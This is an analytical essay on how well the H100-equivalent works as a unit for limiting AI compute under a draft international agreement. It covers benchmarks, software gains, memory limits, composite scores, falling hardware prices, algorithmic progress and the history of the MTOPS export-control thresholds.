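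Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported a measured 20-fold gain on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of agentic work. The benchmark's main score is the number of agents a system can support per megawatt, so the 20 may not be a ratio per chip, and it doesn't exactly confirm the Index's 25. But it suggests that a ratio of 2.5 is far too low for this kind of work.

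*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 18 November) applied the Index to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent could do about 77% more agentic inference than a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.77). Anyone who tracked how many AI agents the world could run by counting H100-equivalents would have greatly underestimated the growth.

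Epoch AI's earlier forecast was lower. In May, Epoch AI found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and expected inference capacity to grow at the slower of those rates in the long run. That model didn't explicitly include communication between chips. The Index does, which may explain some of the difference, but the two estimates also cover different periods and workloads.

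Worldwide, memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic fairly well. Epoch AI estimates the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped at 68–75 million TB/s, equal to that of 20 to 22 million H100s. Its estimate of arithmetic capacity was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the two totals describe roughly the same date, the average AI chip has about the same balance of bandwidth and arithmetic as an H100. Newer chips also have a similar balance: an H100 can do 591 8-bit operations for each byte it reads, a B200 563 and a GB300 625. The H20 was deliberately designed with a much lower ratio, 74. Accounting for bandwidth would therefore change the world total little, whereas accounting for links and memory size, as the Index does, changes it a lot.

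### Software and utilisation

Two owners of identical chips can get very different performance from them, depending on their software. Wing reports that software alone raised the output of AMD's MI355X from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second, a 19-fold gain. The first figure probably reflects immature software more than the chip, but established chips improve too. AIwire reported in 2025 that the H100, a three-year-old chip, had become 1.5 times as fast on Llama 2 70B in a year.

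In November 2026, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* described an AI system that rewrote the software for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from China, on B200s. The new software reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a popular open-source program for the same job, and beat every comparable published result for the GB300, NVIDIA's next chip.

Storage can have a similar effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300s. When the server used only the chips' own memory, 60% of its work on inputs repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Shared flash storage for the caches raised the output per chip 3.7-fold, a gain that an inspector who counted only chips would miss.

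Published estimates of utilisation are less extreme for training. Well-optimised runs typically achieve 35–50% of a chip's peak, and less careful ones can fall to 10–20%. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft agreement's ban threshold at the 50% utilisation it uses, but nearly seven years at 15%.

A utilisation figure is also incomplete without a number format. An H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second is at 40% of its 16-bit peak but 20% of its 8-bit peak. Scher and colleagues' figure of 50% of the 8-bit peak is 990 trillion operations per second, which is the chip's entire 16-bit peak. Their two-year estimate is therefore quite conservative for present methods, at least on H100s.

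Inference is less efficient when memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on NVIDIA chips. The model fit best when it assumed that the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with a small fixed delay per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend exchanging data. These losses cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

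Leaving software out of the unit is the right choice for a legal limit. Otherwise a cluster could become illegal because its owner installed an update or someone else published a better program. But a limit in H100-equivalents caps only the hardware, and software improvements keep raising the number of tokens that hardware can produce.

### Measured benchmarks

One alternative is to run a real workload on each chip and measure how much work it completes. This accounts for memory, links and software without anyone having to decide how to weight each one. Benchmarks of this kind have improved a lot in 2026. Artificial Analysis, for example, replays real coding agents' work on a system and counts how many agents the system can support at an acceptable speed.

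The same system can get very different benchmark scores depending on the test conditions. Nexithon Technologies cites a result for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack from the organisation behind MLPerf. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but each user got only 32 per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second in total, and each user got 161. The totals differ by a factor of 61, and both tests were valid. A treaty that used such a benchmark would have to specify the model, the length of the requests, the number of users and the waiting time, and its drafters could justify choices that lead to a wide range of scores.

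EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark from researchers in Edinburgh and London, rejects single-number rankings. The researchers found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, and they publish a map of trade-offs instead of a ranking. The map is useful to someone buying chips, but an inspector can't use it to decide whether a cluster is over a limit.

Scores also go out of date. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a model benchmark as a snapshot for a given model, scale and platform. SemiAnalysis says software releases can be only days apart, so it repeats its tests every night. It spent more than $3 million on the data for its agentic benchmark, which runs continuously on over 1,000 chips and uses about 2 megawatts. A well-funded inspectorate could afford that, but the owner of two servers would struggle to check the result.

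Incentives would also be a problem under a treaty. Manufacturers now tune their systems to score as high as possible, but an owner near a legal limit would want a low score and could easily get one by using slow software. Inspectors would have to run the tests themselves with the best software available, and then explain to the owner why the cluster's rating is higher than any performance it has achieved.

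### Separate limits on arithmetic and memory

Another approach is to leave the H100-equivalent unchanged and add a limit on memory, as the draft agreement does with its 1,280 GB test. Under a limit on arithmetic alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s in an unmonitored cluster. The memory limit reduces that to 13. The rule therefore covers the chip that the unit most underrates, without requiring anyone to agree on how many H100s an H20 should count as.

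An inspector can check both limits from a data sheet, and neither depends on software or workload. A limit on bandwidth would be nearly as simple, and US export rules already include one for chips of the H200's class. A limit on memory size seems better for clusters, because large models can't run without enough memory, although it would burden owners of old, slow chips.

Unusual designs could escape a limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses chips such as Groq's, which keep weights in fast memory on the processor itself. Their speed doesn't depend on HBM, so HBM bandwidth is a poor measure of them, and FLOP/s doesn't reflect their advantage either. A limit on total memory would be harder to avoid than one on HBM alone. The post also points out that operations can differ in how much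 work they do. FuriosaAI, a chip company, builds its processors around a more complex calculation than ordinary matrix multiplication, so their FLOP/s may not be comparable with a GPU's.

Separate limits do not help researchers who want one total for a country or company. They also leave out the links between chips, so a 72-chip rack would still count the same as nine separate eight-chip servers.

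### Composite scores

A composite score combines several specifications into one number. Li and colleagues at the Shanghai company KunlunMeta proposed one in October 2026 for trading computing power between data centres. Their score is a weighted total of a chip's arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth, interconnect and energy efficiency, with the H100 SXM as the baseline, corrected for network layout, overheating, faults and the load on the machine. The H20 scores 0.75, five times its value in H100-equivalents.

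A value of 0.75 is sensible for decode, and close to the 0.7 for the full server in the earlier example, but it is far too high for training. The result also depends on the weights. Relative to the H100, the H20 has 0.15 of the arithmetic speed, 1.2 times the memory and 1.19 times the bandwidth. Equal weights give a score of 0.85, while putting 80% of the weight on arithmetic and 10% on each of the others gives 0.36. Under a limit of 16 units, an owner could keep 18 H20s with the first set of weights and 44 with the second. Governments would have strong reasons to argue for whichever weights favoured their own chips, and no experiment could show which weights were right.

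Li and colleagues base their published ratings on tests, and acknowledge that nobody can reproduce them from data sheets. When they recalculated the scores from specifications, the results differed by 10.5% for the H200, 31.1% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. They see this as proof that specifications can't measure what a chip will deliver. That conclusion is fair for a market, where a buyer wants to know what the seller can supply now. But the gap would also be a problem for a treaty, because two honest inspectors using different versions of the score could disagree by about three quarters on the same chip.

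The proposal's safeguards are also designed for sellers, who have an incentive to overstate their computing power. Repeated spot checks are meant to make overstating unprofitable. Owners under a treaty would want to understate their computing power instead. If the score included network links and load, they could lower it by unplugging cables or leaving machines idle before an inspection, then reconnect the cables and resume work afterwards. Neither step would change the machines' rated arithmetic speed or installed memory.

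Even people who want composite units don't agree much on how to define them. Li and colleagues list at least five other units called a "standard compute unit" or something similar, each with a different meaning. The one for a planned US futures contract is an H100 running in FP16 for an hour, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips. Traders, who have money at stake if the conversion is inaccurate, chose a unit close to the H100-equivalent.

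For a limit on training clusters, rated arithmetic performance with a separate memory test looks better than any of the composite measures. An estimate of how many AI agents a country could run needs a second figure, such as the Inference Performance Index, reported with its workload.

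## How a unit based on a 2022 chip ages

The age of the H100 matters less to the unit than it seems, even though NVIDIA has released two newer generations of chip since 2022 and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary. Three things can go out of date: the definition of the unit, the threshold that a rule expresses in it, and the match between the unit and useful work. The definition is the least likely to. The threshold can go out of date within a year or two, whatever unit the drafters choose.

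### Units outlast the things they are named after

The H100-equivalent can remain usable after the H100 is obsolete if a rule gives the number, 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, as well as the name of the chip. An inspector in 2040 could then rate a new chip using that number and the chip's data sheet, without needing an H100. Engineers still use horsepower for the same reason: it was fixed at 550 foot-pounds per second, about 746 watts.

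Computing already has an example of a unit based on an aging machine. In its 2006 tests of processor speed, the industry body SPEC scored every computer relative to a 1997 Sun Microsystems computer with a 296 MHz processor. According to WikiChip, SPEC retired those tests only in January 2018, when the reference machine was about 21 years old.

The H100 lost its place in the market much faster than that. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H100 and H200 brought in about 80% of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell made up about a third of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and became the largest source in the next quarter. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the B300 alone brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%. The same article gave the world's total capacity in H100-equivalents, and the H100's falling share of revenue did not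 make that figure less valid.

The H100 is also disappearing from data centres more slowly than from NVIDIA's accounts. In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used chips of the H100's generation. Developers had used earlier generations for frontier training for roughly four years each. A newer reference chip might have a shorter life, because NVIDIA now releases about one generation a year instead of one every two or three.

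Some analysts have switched to a newer chip as their unit. IFP forecasts American and Chinese capacity in B300s running at FP8, and Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index uses the GB300. At 8-bit rates, one B300 in a rack is 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 8 million B300-equivalents. A B300-based unit is still ambiguous about number formats. In IFP's scenarios where companies can exploit FP4, each B300 counts as three B300-equivalents.

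### What 16 units cost now

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents stays the same in operations per second, but reaching it takes fewer chips and less money each year. The draft's 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s is $31,250 per chip, a price that probably includes part of the server. The table uses Epoch AI's price estimates for the chips alone, which run to October 2025. The newer chips in the table are the rack versions.

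| Chip and measure | Typical price | Chips that make 16 units | Cost of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,600 | 16 | $410,000 |
| B200, 8-bit rate | $37,000 | 6.3 | $234,000 |
| B300, 8-bit rate | $43,000 | 6.3 | $272,000 |
| B300, highest TPP | $43,000 | 4.2 | $181,000 |

Measured by 8-bit speed, 16 units cost about a third less in B300s than in H100s. The same reduction would lower the draft's $500,000 to about $330,000. IFP found that the H200 had 70% of the B300's 8-bit performance per dollar, which would lower it to about $350,000. If the rule counts 4-bit speed, the cost is about $220,000.

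Counting only whole chips, an owner could keep six B300s by the 8-bit rate or four by TPP. The draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB also allows four. So a limit that equalled two ordinary servers of H100s now equals half a server of B300s. It allows even fewer Rubin chips, which count as 8.8 units each by the 8-bit rate.

The price of a unit fell from about $30,700 with an H100 in 2023 to $17,000 with a B300 in 2025. That is a 1.3-fold improvement a year, the same rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives for hardware in general. At this rate, 16 units would cost about $300,000 in 2027 and $135,000 in 2030.

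Cheaper hardware doesn't by itself make 16 units more dangerous, because they still need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the draft's assumed utilisation, whether they cost $500,000 or $5,000. But it weakens the other half of the argument, that the limit affects hardly anyone. More university departments and small companies will own a covered cluster every year, so inspectors will have more owners to check. Someone who wants to break the rules can also afford more small clusters.

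### Better algorithms weaken the limit much faster

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If developers need g times fewer operations each year, then after t years a cluster of 16 units can do the work that once took

16 × gᵗ units

Estimates of g vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about six. The researchers combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and difficulty to compare models that had never taken the same test. They describe their results as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six.

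| Yearly gain | What 16 units can do after one year | After two years | Limit that would restore the original effect after two years | Time for 16 H100s to match the original 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 units' work | 64 | 4 units | 183 days |
| 3-fold | 48 | 144 | 1.8 | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 96 | 576 | 0.44 | 20 days |

At Ho and colleagues' rate, 16 units can do what 576 would have done two years earlier. To keep its original effect, the limit would have to be so low that no one could keep even one H100 outside a monitored facility. Falling hardware prices add to the problem. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, training that needed $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 would need about $8,000 worth in 2027. With threefold algorithmic gains, it would need about $33,000 worth.

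The figure of 576 may not be accurate, because the calculation assumes that gains measured on leading models also help small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale, or even harm, and help more as training runs grow. He illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that runs only part of the model for each token might save about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would probably miss some of the gains.

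The calculation also assumes that the cluster's owner knows the latest methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and the draft would ban the research that produces new ones. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the limit would never weaken, but relying on that would be risky. A steady yearly rate is also a simplification, because a single advance can bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the two-year run on 16 H100s to about 100 days. Progress may also be speeding up. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) covers an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

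The best recent evidence from inside an AI laboratory supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test their ideas. A limit on hardware may therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs that use them.

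Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which alarmed some supporters of hardware limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since small, unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest may have used more. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which leaves a wide margin today. But 10²⁶ is only a hundred times the draft's ban threshold. If the gains carried over fully to smaller runs, a sixfold yearly improvement would close that gap in about two and a half years, and a threefold one in a little over four.

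Scher and colleagues accept that progress of this kind would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. With threefold gains each year, a gaming card with a third of an H100's capacity could, after three and a half years, do work that originally required 16 units. Hardware improvement alone, at 1.3-fold a year, would take about fifteen years to give a card of the same price a capacity of 16 units.

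### MTOPS, a unit that did go out of date

The match between a unit and useful work can also decay, as it has for the H100-equivalent in inference. American export officials had this trouble with an earlier unit for computers, which didn't depend on any product. From 1991 to 2006 they rated machines by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For a single processor the formula was

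theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

where R is the calculating rate in MTOPS and WL the word length, the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. For machines with several processors, further rules combined the ratings.

Computers improved so quickly that the government kept raising the thresholds. The table shows the level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China, India and Russia.

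| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

For civilian buyers, that is a 27-fold increase in six years. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials expected computers with eight mass-market processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. They used much the same reasoning in 2002. IT World Canada reported that the administration expected systems with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be sold in large numbers, and believed that other countries would sell such machines if the United States didn't.

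Officials therefore set the threshold according to what they thought they could control, which wasn't necessarily what was safe to export. The law required the President to justify each change by considering foreign availability, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered 22 military applications, while a study for the government had identified 172 that ran on computers at or below the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also called for more thorough analysis of the next increase.

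GAO also reported in 2000 that government experts and industry representatives considered MTOPS itself "outdated and invalid". The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out memory retrieval times and the connections between parts of the machine. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and company representatives had found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

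Clusters were a bigger problem because the rules applied to individual computers, and people could link ordinary machines, each below the threshold, into systems of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis quoted by GAO, ignoring this "leads to a false sense of security". The draft agreement avoids the mistake by adding up all the chips in a cluster.

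MTOPS lasted more than five years after that criticism. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT), after the United States and Japan had persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the formula:

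APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which let supercomputers process long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The department based the higher weight on the share of peak performance that vector machines achieved in applications of interest.

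The guide gives two reasons for the change. CTP no longer ranked computers correctly, because it overrated machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers. It had also become hard to calculate. The calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer. Officials wanted a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. People choose the H100-equivalent for similar reasons.

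Weighted teraflops didn't solve the problem of clusters. An ordinary processor in the guide's examples performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 GHz:

2 × 2.6 × 10⁻³ × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

A server with four of these processors has 0.00624 WT. Any number of these servers joined by Ethernet has the same rating, because the rules didn't add machines together across standard networks. A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 processors of the same speed, on Cray's own network, has 6.39 WT, more than a thousand times the rating of an Ethernet cluster with the same number of processors. Engineers had reasons to value the Cray's network more highly, but a patient buyer could get a lot of computing out of the Ethernet cluster.

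AI has since made the formula a poor guide in another way, because the formula ignores arithmetic below 64 bits and neural networks don't need 64-bit precision. An H100 is rated at about 20 weighted teraflops because it can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. A chip without 64-bit arithmetic is rated at zero, however fast it runs at 8 bits. The Commerce Department designed the unit for scientific and military calculations, and it still suits those. MTOPS and weighted teraflops both went out of date even though neither used a reference chip, so dropping the H100 wouldn't keep a new unit from going out of date too.

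### Changing the unit or changing the limit

Replacing the H100 with the B300 as the reference chip would make the unit easier to picture for a while, but it could also lead to mistakes. A legislator who changed the chip but kept the limit at 16 would raise it to 40 H100-equivalents. The correct conversion is 6.3 B300-equivalents, and rounding that up to 7 would raise the limit by about 11%. Old and new estimates would remain comparable only if everyone used the same number format and published the conversion. Because the B300 will soon be an old chip too, the change doesn't seem worth making in a law.

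Changing the formula disrupts a data series more than changing the reference chip, because no single constant converts the old figures. SPEC has had this problem repeatedly. According to *The SPEC Benchmarks*, its first suite gave each machine one overall score, the SPECmark, but the 1992 suite had separate scores for whole-number and floating-point work and no overall score. New suites followed in 1995, 2000 and 2006. To build a long trend, a researcher has to find machines tested on both the old and new suites. If the H100-equivalent formula changed, analysts would have to recalculate every chip's value from its specifications, which is possible as long as they keep the chip counts as well as the totals.

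A unit tied to no product, such as TPP, avoids disputes over which chip to use but doesn't update the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed ignoring hardware and comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers this better than compute alone because so much progress now comes from efficiency. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Perplexity also can't replace a limit on clusters, since there is no model to measure until somebody has trained one. It might still help officials decide when to change the hardware limit.

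Another option is to set the limit as a share of the leading AI supercomputer's capacity. In March 2025 that supercomputer had 200,000 H100-class chips, so 16 units were 0.008% of it. The same share of Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is 88 units. Such a limit would keep the burden on small owners from growing, but it would loosen as the largest developers expanded, even though better algorithms would justify tightening it. MTOPS thresholds had a similar weakness, because officials kept raising them as commercial computers got faster.

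Relative limits make more sense for the leading companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They measure compute in GPU-hours weighted by chip type, so they still need conversion ratios, but the reference chip cancels out when one total is divided by another. The disadvantage is that a company could keep to its 20% and still do more research each year by buying more chips. Dean and Larsen also think the basic method isn't robust enough against companies that try to cheat, though they believe extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

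The draft agreement keeps the unit fixed and lets a technical body propose changes to the threshold, subject to veto by any member of the Executive Council. Monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would help the body notice algorithmic progress and decide how far to adjust the limits. This is the most sensible of the arrangements because it updates the threshold, which is the part that goes out of date. But a single veto keeps the old limit in place, and that limit becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. An automatic yearly reduction would instead lower the limit unless the Council voted to stop it.

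Lowering a limit is also harder than raising one. When the United States raised its MTOPS thresholds, exporters gained sales. A cut from 16 units to 8 would require someone who had legally bought two H100 servers to give up one or move them to a monitored facility. Halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, and less than five months if they improve sixfold. An automatic reduction that kept pace with threefold gains would lower the limit from 16 to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of 16 to be hard to find, so their agreement depends far more on slowing algorithmic research than on revising the limit.
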